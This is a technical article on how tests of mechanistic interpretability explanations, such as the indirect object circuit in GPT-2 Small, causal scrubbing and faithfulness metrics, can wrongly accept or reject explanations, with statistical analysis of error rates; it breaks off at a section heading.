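# False Positives and False Negatives in Tests of Explanations of AI Models

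## Explanations, tests and the two kinds of error

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers write the training procedure, which sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Nobody writes the computation itself, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers almost never understand it. Researchers therefore propose explanations, such as that certain parts of the network find a repeated name, or that a direction in its internal state stores the position of a word. They test an explanation by changing something inside the network and watching the output, or by comparing the explanation's score with a baseline. Such a test can pass a wrong explanation, which is a false positive, or fail a correct one, which is a false negative.

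### The indirect object task in GPT-2 Small

Much of the work on these errors concerns one kind of sentence and one small language model, GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Like other transformers, GPT-2 Small splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. For every token it keeps a list of 768 numbers, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the token's original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The paper describes it as a communication channel because every layer reads from it and adds its output to it.

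GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads move information from one token's residual stream to another's, and the MLP works on each token separately. It expands the 768 numbers in the token's residual stream into 3,072 hidden units, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to 768. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's residual stream into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher its probability.

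In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how this model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave some milk to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. Over 100,000 generated sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between the two names, so a value of 3.5 means odds of about 33 to 1. The model's average probability for the right name was only 49%, because much of the rest went to other words. The logit difference ignores those words and compares only the two names.

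Wang and colleagues traced that choice to a chain of attention heads. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. At the last token, four S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 use this record to write a signal for which name position to avoid, here the second. They also write a weaker signal for the token to avoid, "John". Three Name Mover heads in layers 9 and 10 read the signals, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Including supporting and backup heads, the account covers 26 heads in seven classes. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because a one-token answer is easy to score and because new findings can be compared with the published circuit.

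### Circuits, subspaces and features

The 26 heads and the connections between them form a circuit, a subgraph of the model's components and connections that its proponents say carries out a task. To check such a claim, a researcher can switch off everything outside the circuit and see whether the circuit alone still assigns Mary the higher probability. The claim can be wrong because the circuit leaves out a head the model uses, because it includes one the model does not use, or because the claim misdescribes what a head does.

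Some explanations make a more specific claim, that a particular subspace encodes a piece of information. A layer's activations define a point in a space with many dimensions, and a subspace is a set of directions in that space, often just one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, reasoned that the signal "avoid the first name" or "avoid the second name" has only two values, so one direction could carry it. They looked for that direction in the residual stream at the last token, after the S-Inhibition heads write to it and before the Name Movers read from it. If they had the right direction, an activation's projection on it (its coordinate along that direction) should differ between the two name orders, and the Name Movers should respond to that projection. A direction can distinguish the two name orders even if the Name Movers don't respond to it.

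A feature is a property of the input that a model supposedly represents. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They then label an entry by inspecting the inputs on which it is active. Sharkey and colleagues cite an entry whose activity tracked the grammatical acceptability of sentences more accurately than the official labels of CoLA, the dataset under study. They also concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, which makes it harder to say what would count as getting one wrong.

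### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation replaces a component's output with a reference value. On the milk sentence, a researcher might set one Name Mover head's output at the last token to zero and measure how far the logit difference falls. But zero is arbitrary, and later layers may depend on the head's usual output level. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, so they instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave some milk to". This average still carries the information that a name belongs at that position, but not which name.

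Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which an experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves an activation, and uses it to overwrite the same activation when running the model on "The Colosseum is in". If this makes "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome", the activation carries something about which landmark the sentence names. Ablating the activation would be less informative, because it may also carry the fact that the text is English or that the sentence is about a place, and damage to any of this information could change the answer. Patching can only detect information that differs between the two prompts, so a patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence could show where the model represents the language, but not the landmark.

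The same method works on a subspace. Write **a** for the activation on the milk sentence and **v** for a direction of length 1. Let *p* be the projection of **a** on **v**, and *p′* the projection on a sentence with the names in the other order ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave some milk to"). The patched activation is

**a** + (*p′* − *p*)**v**,

which changes the coordinate along **v** and leaves every other direction alone. If **v** carries the position signal, the Name Movers should now avoid the first name, Mary, and the model should lean towards John.

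Zhang and Nanda found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that results depend a good deal on how researchers carry out the patch. They recommend making the second prompt by swapping in similar tokens, which keeps the input ordinary, and measuring the patch's effect by logit difference.

### How a test goes wrong

Crossing the truth of an explanation with the verdict of a test gives four outcomes.

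| | The test accepts it | The test rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is correct | Correct acceptance | False negative (wrongful rejection) |
| The explanation is wrong | False positive (spurious acceptance) | Correct rejection |

The Name Movers show how easily a false negative arises. Suppose the explanation is that these three heads copy the answer to the output, and the test is to ablate all three and see whether the behaviour collapses. When Wang and colleagues did this, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little of the copying took over. From the small drop alone, someone could have wrongly concluded that the Name Movers hardly matter.

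Patching can also miss inputs that matter, depending on the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component C that needs both of two inputs, A and B. If a researcher starts from a run on an altered prompt and restores only A to its original value, nothing happens because B is still altered, so A looks irrelevant. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A works, but altering A in a run on the original prompt changes nothing because B is enough. A true claim that A matters can therefore fail a test in either direction, depending on whether C needs both inputs or only one.

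The logit difference has advantages, but it can produce a false positive when a patch merely damages the model. Damage pulls the model's predictions towards uniformity, which tends to lower the higher logit more. Suppose an altered prompt gives Mary a logit of 10 and John 14. A damaging patch could raise the difference, Mary minus John, from −4 to 0 mainly by lowering John's logit, and this would look like half of a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately to see which one changed.

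A researcher who demands larger effects before accepting an explanation will admit fewer wrong ones and turn away more correct ones.

### What a significance level limits

Statistical tests quantify the two errors relative to a null hypothesis, a claim that the test rejects only if the data are strongly inconsistent with it. The significance level, customarily 5%, is the highest allowed probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis. Power is the probability of rejecting a false one, and it depends on how far the hypothesis is from the truth and how much data there is. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that failing to reject a null hypothesis does not show that it is true.

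That warning matters here because researchers can make the explanation's success either the null hypothesis or the alternative. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) do both in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. In one of their tests, the null hypothesis is, roughly, that the candidate circuit fails to beat 90% of random circuits at reproducing the model's behaviour. Rejecting it counts in the circuit's favour, so a 5% significance level caps the rate at which circuits that fall short of that standard pass the test. In another, the null hypothesis is that the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other on a random prompt. Rejecting this one counts against the circuit, so the 5% level caps the false negative rate instead, and the false positive rate depends entirely on the test's power.

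A simplified version of the second test shows how large the gap can be. It compares the circuit and the model on 10 prompts and rejects equality only if one of them wins at least 9. A circuit that performs as well as the model fails about 2% of the time. A faulty circuit that loses to the model on 70% of prompts in the long run fails only about 15% of the time, so about 85% of such circuits pass. With 100 prompts and a cut-off of 61 wins, the test rejects about 98% of these faulty circuits, while equally good circuits still fail less than 5% of the time.

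A significance level limits false positives about explanations only if the null hypothesis is that the explanation is wrong. Even then, the limit applies only to explanations that are wrong in the way the null hypothesis describes. For example, a circuit may outperform nearly all random circuits and still omit half the mechanism.

### How many accepted explanations are wrong

Even when the null hypothesis is that an explanation is wrong and the test works as designed, more than 5% of the explanations accepted at a 5% false-positive rate can be wrong. Colquhoun (2014) showed this for candidate drugs in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, and the same arithmetic applies to explanations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate explanations are correct. At 80% power, the test accepts 80 of the correct ones. At a 5% false-positive rate, it also accepts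 45 of the 900 wrong ones. Of the 125 accepted explanations, 36% are wrong.

A stricter test improves the accepted set and loses more of the truth:

| False-positive rate | Power | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong share of accepted | Correct and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 80 | 45 | 36% | 20 |
| 1% | 60% | 60 | 9 | 13% | 40 |

Which row is better depends on what each error costs.

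The 36% figure assumes that one candidate in ten is correct. *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’*, a published reply to Colquhoun, points out that if 55% of hypotheses are correct, about 5% of positive results are false. Lower power raises that percentage. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* runs the same calculation as the one behind the 36% figure, but with 30% power, and finds that 60% of positive results are false.

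For interpretability the base rate is usually a guess, and it probably varies with how the candidates arose. A hypothesis that a researcher has refined over months is more likely to be true before testing than one entry in an automatic sweep. The indirect object circuit gives some idea of the base rate in a sweep, since its 26 heads make up 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position in the model. If that circuit is right, and a test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power were run on every pair, about 85% of the pairs it flagged would be false positives.

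*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of these quantities are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. One common error is to mistake the probability of the data given a hypothesis for the probability of the hypothesis given the data.

### Why the error rates are hard to observe

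Filling in the table of four outcomes requires knowing which explanations are correct. For a model that learned its mechanism in training, that knowledge would have to come from interpretability research, whose tests are the ones being evaluated. Expert accounts are an imperfect substitute. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an automated research system with published circuit analyses and found that some disagreements cast doubt on the publications. One head in Pythia-160M, another small language model, had been labeled a "previous-token head" in published work for its role in the indirect object task. On 150 passages of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

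The label may still be correct. The head may behave as described on indirect object sentences and differently elsewhere, and patching results apply only to the kinds of prompt on which researchers obtained them. Whether the test that supported the label produced a false positive depends on how much text the label is supposed to cover, and published explanations often don't specify this. In models whose mechanism someone wrote by hand or compiled from a known program, however, researchers can check a test's result against the known mechanism.

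## Faithfulness tests for circuits

Nobody knows GPT-2 Small's true mechanism, so researchers judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit running alone reproduces the full model's behaviour.

### Running a circuit alone

Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit for the indirect object task in this way. For the milk sentence, the procedure is:

1. Store each attention head's average output, at each token position, over the sentences with three unrelated names.
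2. Run the model on the milk sentence. At every head and position outside the circuit, replace the head's output with the stored average.
3. Let the later parts of the model compute from this mixture of real and average outputs. The MLPs run as usual, because Wang and colleagues investigated only attention heads.
4. Read off the logit difference between Mary and John.

Averaging the result over many sentences gives the circuit's score, F(C). Write F(M) for the full model's average logit difference. The faithfulness gap is

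|F(M) − F(C)|,

which came to 0.46 for this circuit, against a model score of 3.56. The same result as a ratio, F(C)/F(M), is 87%. A ratio above 100% means that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the model does, and a negative ratio means that it prefers the wrong one.

On a normalised faithfulness ratio where 1 is a perfect match, a score above 1 is as much a mismatch as a score below 1. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for circuits of sparse-autoencoder features in a small model, Pythia-70M. The model had to continue sentences that invite a wrong reading at first, such as "After the woman drank the water was all gone". One of their circuits scored 0.20 and another 3.48. They took both scores as signs of missing features, and found that a score near 1 would require many hundreds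 of them.

### Completeness

A circuit can match the model and still omit parts that the model uses, for instance when either of two pathways would be enough and the circuit contains only one. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness. For every subset K of the circuit, removing K from the circuit and from the full model should leave the two with similar scores. The incompleteness score for K is

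|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|,

where C∖K is the circuit without K and M∖K is the model without K. Suppose K is the three Name Movers. The full model still performs well without them, because backup heads take over, so a circuit that lacks the backup heads will have a large incompleteness score.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample: random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets built up one element at a time to make the score as large as possible. The random subsets and the classes gave small scores, which made the circuit look complete. The third method found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, and by this method the circuit fails the test.

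They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads and without the Negative Name Movers, two heads that make the right name less likely. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so on faithfulness alone it scores better than the fuller circuit. Random and class-wise removals showed that it was less complete. But the deliberate search, the strictest version of the test, gave both circuits similarly high incompleteness scores, so it did not show which was better.

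### Causal scrubbing

Running a circuit alone tests which parts matter but gives little evidence about what each part computes. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test of both. The researcher writes the explanation as a small computation and states which part of the model corresponds to each step. The test then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

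Take a model that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is above 3, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. A further part, C, supposedly doesn't matter. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test works backwards from the output:

1. D receives activations from A, B and C, so each of them needs a replacement.
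2. For A, draw an input whose first number is also above 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For B, separately draw an input whose second number is above 3, such as (1, 9, 2).
4. For C, draw any input at all.
5. Apply the same rule further back. A supposedly uses only the first number, so the second and third numbers that reach A come from yet another random input.
6. Compute D from these activations and score the output against the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

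Averaged over many inputs and draws, the loss (the model's error score) should stay where it was if the hypothesis is right. Redwood Research reports the share of performance recovered,

(L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model),

where L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct answers at random. In a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced, a claim about which three heads inform the output recovered 93%. Adding claims about where those heads get their information reduced this to 72%. For heads that continue repeated sequences in a two-layer language model, a simple account recovered 35% and a refined one 86%.

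A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so it has more ways to fail. The 93% claim may score higher than the 72% claim only because it is less specific, not because it is closer to the truth.

Redwood Research also argues for resampling activations instead of replacing them with zeros or averages. The usual claim about a component outside the circuit is that its information about the current input doesn't matter, not that the model would work equally well without the component. A randomly drawn activation stays within the component's normal range and breaks only its connection to the current input, while zeros and averages may take the model outside its normal operating conditions.

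### Errors that cancel

F(C) and the scrubbed loss are both averages, and an average can stay the same while the individual results change. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) examines this on small computations that its authors built by hand, so they knew the true mechanism. It first reports a success, on a computation that added four digits in a fixed order. The authors tested all 24 possible claims about the order. The true order gave a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers, and the loss rose as the claimed order departed further from the true one.

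Another computation added up a list of numbers but always returned 2 too many. The last number in the list was +1 or −1 with equal probability. The authors tested the false hypothesis that the computation ignores the last number, which allows causal scrubbing to replace it with a random draw:

| True last number | Number swapped in | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
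| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 2 | 2 |

The average error is 2 before and after, so the false hypothesis recovers the full loss. The test could have registered a failure, since shuffled answers give an average error of 6. Checking each case separately reveals the problem, because the error changes in half of them.

This kind of cancellation requires a model that makes mistakes. If the loss is already zero on every input, a swap can only raise it or leave it unchanged, so no decrease can offset an increase. A language model's loss on ordinary text never reaches zero, so some cancellation is always possible.

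Even when the model answers correctly, a circuit can overshoot the model's logit difference on some prompts and fall short on others, and these errors can cancel in the average score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reported this for the indirect object circuit. Scores on individual prompts varied widely around the average, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

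Checking every input doesn't catch everything either. Suppose three components of a model add up to

f(x) = sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x),

and the hypothesis is that one component computes sin(x) and the other two don't matter. The one-term circuit gives exactly the model's output for every x. Causal scrubbing accepts it, because the procedure uses the same random input x′ for all the supposedly irrelevant components that feed a given step, and sin(x′) − sin(x′) is zero. The completeness criterion accepts it too. Removing the one component leaves nothing in the circuit, and what remains in the model, sin(x) − sin(x), is also zero. To expose the error, a researcher has to remove the negative term by itself. The output then becomes 2 sin(x), although according to the hypothesis it shouldn't change.

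The Negative Name Movers are inhibitory parts of a real model. Redwood Research warns that leaving out such parts can make an incomplete explanation appear to account for all of a model's performance. It also describes a case in which scrubbing improves the model. If two terms with variance 1 always move together, their sum has variance 4. Scrubbing that samples them independently reduces the variance to 2. If the extra variation was harmful noise, a hypothesis that ignores the link between the terms scores better than it should.

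Some wrong explanations pass the test because the test inputs don't distinguish them from the right one. If two properties always occur together in those inputs, a detector for one can be mistaken for a detector for the other. And if a hypothesis treats a sorting procedure as a single step, the test checks only whether the list comes out sorted, not which sorting algorithm the model uses.

### Worst-case inputs

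An average can also hide a small group of inputs on which a circuit fails badly. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such groups by running each of three published circuits on a million pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair was the input, and the other supplied the replacement activations for everything outside the circuit. The paper compared the circuit's next-token probabilities with the model's using KL divergence, which is 0 when the two agree exactly and grows as the circuit gives less probability to tokens that the model favours.

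For the indirect object circuit, the divergence averaged 5.15, exceeded 9.25 for 1% of pairs, and reached a maximum of 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such contexts. The circuit for another GPT-2 Small task, completing a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a number above 41, matched the model more closely. Its divergence averaged 2.09, with a maximum of 5.31, and even in the ten worst cases its most likely token was the same as the model's.

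A bad worst case can come from the choice of replacement prompt rather than a flaw in the circuit. In the original indirect object data, each sentence and its replacement differed only in the names, but the pairs in this test could also differ in the object and the place. In a third task, the model predicts which parameter of a Python function a description will mention next. Seven of the ten worst cases used the same replacement prompt, which had a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to answer "file". Parts of the model outside the circuit can evidently affect the answer when the replacement prompt contains a competing one. They may not do so on ordinary prompts, so a circuit that is sound for ordinary prompts could fail this test.

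### Backup components

Backup heads make the Name Movers look unimportant under ablation. Wang and colleagues guessed that these backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same backup behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout.

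McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways on factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let all later layers recompute. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablating a layer should also disrupt later layers that depend on it. The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, and the two measures had little correlation outside the last layers.

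In detailed examples, ablating one attention layer caused a later attention layer to contribute more than usual. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less. Suppose a layer adds 2 to the answer's logit, and removing it causes later layers to contribute 1.5 more. The ablation then lowers the logit by only 0.5, so an important layer looks minor.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related effect that occurs without ablation. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, and reverses more when the previous layer writes more. Ablating a layer in such a model also removes what the next layer would have corrected, so the output should change less than the ablated layer's own contribution suggests.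 The effect was absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads in the indirect object task.

A function spread over many heads produces the same kind of false negative. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how the model Qwen3-4B learns arbitrary labels from its prompt. After a dozen examples in which complaints are labeled "bar" and pleasant remarks "foo", the model can label a new sentence. Their score is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. Removing any single one of the heads that look up the label lowered this score by at most 0.09. Removing twenty of them together lowered it by 0.74, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

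These errors arise when a researcher removes a component and checks whether performance drops. Running a circuit alone avoids much of the problem, because the backup heads outside the circuit stay at their replacement values and can't compensate. The result then depends on those values.

### The choice of replacement value

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then retested the indirect object circuit with several variations of the method. Replacing activations with those from one random prompt gave lower faithfulness scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating at every token position, instead of only where the circuit's description requires it, also lowered the scores.

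Another choice is whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes a component's output for everything downstream, whereas ablating an edge changes only what one later component receives from it. Edge ablation gave much higher scores. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges and token positions, so a test at that level fits their hypothesis best. That test put the median score well above 100%, whereas the published 87% came from ablating nodes.

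A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on how results are averaged across prompts. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1 and the circuit's are 2 and 0.5, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 61%, while averaging the ratios for each prompt (50% and 500%) gives 275%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages by averaging the ratios.

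In one case, which circuit was correct depended on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that reports what proportion of the characters so far are x's. A program called Tracr had compiled it from a known algorithm. One connection in the transformer carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resampling preserves this information and zeroing removes it, so a circuit without the connection passes the test under resampling but fails under zeroing.

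An earlier study used resampling to search for circuits but scored the results against a reference circuit suited to zero ablation. All three of its search methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead used the reference circuit suited to resampling, all three methods recovered it perfectly, which showed that the apparent mistakes came from the choice of reference circuit.

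The indirect object task also requires a choice between averages and zeros as replacements for activations outside the circuit. With averages over similar sentences, the circuit only has to supply the right name. With zeros, it also has to predict that a name comes next. If the circuit passes with averages but fails with zeros, a researcher who wants to explain only the choice of name would consider the failure a false negative, while one who wants to explain the whole prediction would consider the pass a false positive.

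Gao and Gao met a more extreme version of the problem. They identified 67 heads for the labelling task and replaced the output of every other head at the last token. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the score on prompts with rare-word labels fell from +1.13 to −0.79, so the 67 heads seemed to preserve nothing. But a random set of the same size scored −0.83, and keeping no heads gave −0.82. The replacement values were 2.5 times as far from the heads' normal outputs as averages over the task's own prompts were, and using them for about a thousand heads put the late layers in an abnormal state. Since the test couldn't distinguish the proposed circuit from an empty one, failing it was no evidence against the circuit.

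When Gao and Gao took the replacement values from prompts with the same task and the same pair of labels, the test did separate the candidates. The score fell from the full model's +1.14 by 0.47 with the 79 heads, 0.98 with a random set, and 0.95 with no heads. They had added 12 heads since the earlier test, so the two results aren't for exactly the same circuit.

In their first attempt at matched values, they mistakenly took the replacement activations from the next prompt on the list, although the data listed each prompt twice in a row, once with each pair of labels. When the labels were invented, the next prompt contained the same examples under different labels, so the heads outside the circuit still carried useful evidence. The 79 heads appeared to beat the full model by 0.49, but after the correction they fell 0.28 short of it. In a different set of prompts, where the labels were meaningful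 words, the next prompt had the two labels swapped, so the same mistake supplied evidence for the wrong answer and made circuits look worse than they were.

Gao and Gao later expanded the circuit to 189 heads, which they consider complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. With matched resampling, these heads alone scored 1.26 above the full model on the rare-word labels. The circuit is therefore further from the model than a random set of the same size, whose gap is 0.98, by the absolute measure that Wang and colleagues used. These failures are very different, because the random set loses the behaviour while the circuit exaggerates it. But the circuit omits heads that suppress the answer in the full model, and it would fail by the standard that Hanna and Mueller applied to their score of 3.48.

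### Averages, single inputs or worst cases

Replacement values that preserve a lot of information about the task make false positives more likely, because the circuit has to compute less by itself. Values far from the model's normal activations make false negatives more likely. A test is easier to pass if the hypothesis is vague or the score is averaged over prompts, and harder to pass if the test searches for the worst subset, prompt or replacement. Comparison with random circuits helps to show whether a test is too lenient or too harsh to distinguish faithful circuits from unfaithful ones.

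Researchers disagree about how to combine results across inputs, and the discussion beneath *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* sets out the main positions. A developer of causal scrubbing defended averages, arguing that an explanation of why a model does well on a dataset shouldn't have to reproduce random interference that makes some answers slightly better and others slightly worse. A critic replied that a mechanism with no net effect on one dataset may matter a great deal on another. For example, a leftover memorised rule could be harmless in testing but ruin the model's answers elsewhere. The critic proposed comparing the altered model's outputs with the original's on each input, instead of comparing their average losses.

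The critic's position seems stronger when the explanation is about mechanism. If a component is irrelevant to a task, swapping its activations should leave every output on that task nearly unchanged, so changes that cancel out in the average are evidence that the component is relevant. An average is enough to test the narrower claim that the circuit accounts for the model's average performance.

The same developer also suggested judging a hypothesis by the permitted set of swaps that makes it look worst. This would catch both the sum with the offset and the one-term sine circuit, because removing only the negative term is a permitted swap. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* agrees that this would deal with its examples, but expects a maximum to be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

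A maximum also depends on how many inputs the researcher tries. A high percentile is easier to interpret, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many independent samples it takes to bound one. To bound the 95th percentile of the divergence with 95% confidence, a researcher can use the 96th percentile of 1,282 samples. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes 31,236 samples if the margin is 0.05 percentage points. Such a bound covers only inputs from the distribution the researcher sampled, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's indirect object data contained only eight different objects to give.

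## Hypothesis tests for circuits and the error each one limits

Someone has to choose a cut-off to decide whether the indirect object circuit's faithfulness ratio of 87% is high enough to pass. Shi and colleagues tried to give that decision a statistical basis with five hypothesis tests, which they applied to six circuits from earlier work. Every test has a 5% significance level, but the type of error that level limits varies from test to test.

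| Test | Null hypothesis | If the test rejects it, the circuit | Error the 5% level limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the model are about equally likely to outscore each other on an input | fails | False negative |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the full model's | fails | False negative |
| Minimality | Removing an edge of the circuit has more effect than removing a randomly added edge, over 90% of the time | fails | False negative |
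| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | passes | False positive |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | passes | False positive |

In the equivalence, independence and minimality tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the property being tested, so a bad circuit passes whenever the data are too few or too noisy to show the fault. Shi and colleagues call these tests stringent and consider a pass strong evidence for a circuit. A pass is strong evidence only if the tests have high power, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a faulty circuit.

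### Equivalence and the number of inputs

Write θ for the probability that the circuit outscores the model on a random input. The null hypothesis of the equivalence test is

|θ − ½| < ε.

Shi and colleagues set the tolerance ε to 0.1, so any θ between 40% and 60% counts as equivalent. The test counts the inputs on which the circuit wins and calculates how unlikely that count would be if θ were 60%, the top of that range.

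With 20 inputs, the test rejects equivalence only if the circuit outscores the model on at least 17 or at most 3 of them. Also rejecting at 16 and 4 wins would raise the false negative rate for a circuit at the 60% edge to 5.1%, just over the limit. A circuit that outscores the model on 70% of inputs is a poor copy of it, but it wins 17 or more times out of 20 only about 11% of the time, so it passes about 89% of the time. With 500 inputs, the upper cut-off is 319 wins, and this circuit would average 350 and pass only about 0.1% of the time. A circuit that loses on 70% of inputs has the same chances of passing.

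The null hypothesis can instead be that the circuit is faulty, meaning that θ is at least 60% or at most 40%. The circuit then passes only if the data rule out both ranges, each at the 5% level. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests. The table compares the two versions of the test for a sound circuit (θ = 50%) and a faulty one (θ = 70%).

| Inputs | Null is equivalence: sound circuit passes | Null is equivalence: faulty circuit passes | Null is non-equivalence: sound circuit passes | Null is non-equivalence: faulty circuit passes |
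|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.7% | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 37% | 24% | under 0.1% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 10% | 77% | under 0.1% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.5% | under 0.1% |

With 20 inputs, no circuit can pass the reversed test, because passing requires ruling out both a 60% win rate, which takes 7 or fewer wins, and a 40% win rate, which takes 13 or more. With 500 inputs, the two versions almost always agree. Between those sizes, having too few inputs makes a circuit more likely to pass the original test and less likely to pass the reversed one.

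This test counts only whether the circuit or the model scored higher on each input, not by how much, and more data can't fix that weakness. A circuit that scores far above the model on half the inputs and far below it on the other half passes at any sample size. A circuit that scores a thousandth of a logit below the model on every input fails.

### Putting the burden of proof on the explanation

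Reversed tests have begun to appear in work on model internals. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses one to compare linear probes with small neural network probes across ten models. The null hypothesis is that the average scores of the two kinds of probe differ by at least 0.03, and they count as performing alike only if the test rejects it.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses a reversed test because it has more than 11,000 paired trials. With that much data, an ordinary test would reject "no better than chance" even for an effect far too small to matter. The paper instead calculates the narrowest margin around chance that the data can show the effect lies within, which also removes the need to choose a margin.

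A reversed test needs enough data to accept sound explanations, so it helps to calculate the sample size beforehand. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) gives an approximate power formula for comparing two training methods over repeated runs. In the range useful for planning, the formula is within about 3 percentage points of a more exact calculation.

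*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies the same principle to circuits. The researcher states a required level of fidelity and tests the circuit on sampled inputs and interventions until the lower end of a confidence interval exceeds that level. But an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the number of tests is fixed in advance. A researcher who checks the interval after 100, 500 and 1,000 tests and stops at the first favourable result will certify too many circuits.

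Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with, say, a 95% probability of all containing the true value. After 738 tests with scores between 0 and 1, the simplest version gives an interval that extends about 0.11 to either side of the average, compared with 0.05 for an ordinary interval of the kind Asiaee uses. A version that adapts to the variance of the scores cut the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments, which included indirect object circuits in GPT-2 Small.

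A researcher who wants to draw a conclusion from a failure to reject the null hypothesis can at least report the test's power. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found no reliable evidence that language models copy common and rare tokens by different mechanisms. They reported that their test had 80% power only for accuracy differences of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. They also trained small transformers to follow two rules that depended on different components, and confirmed that their methods could detect that difference.

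### Independence

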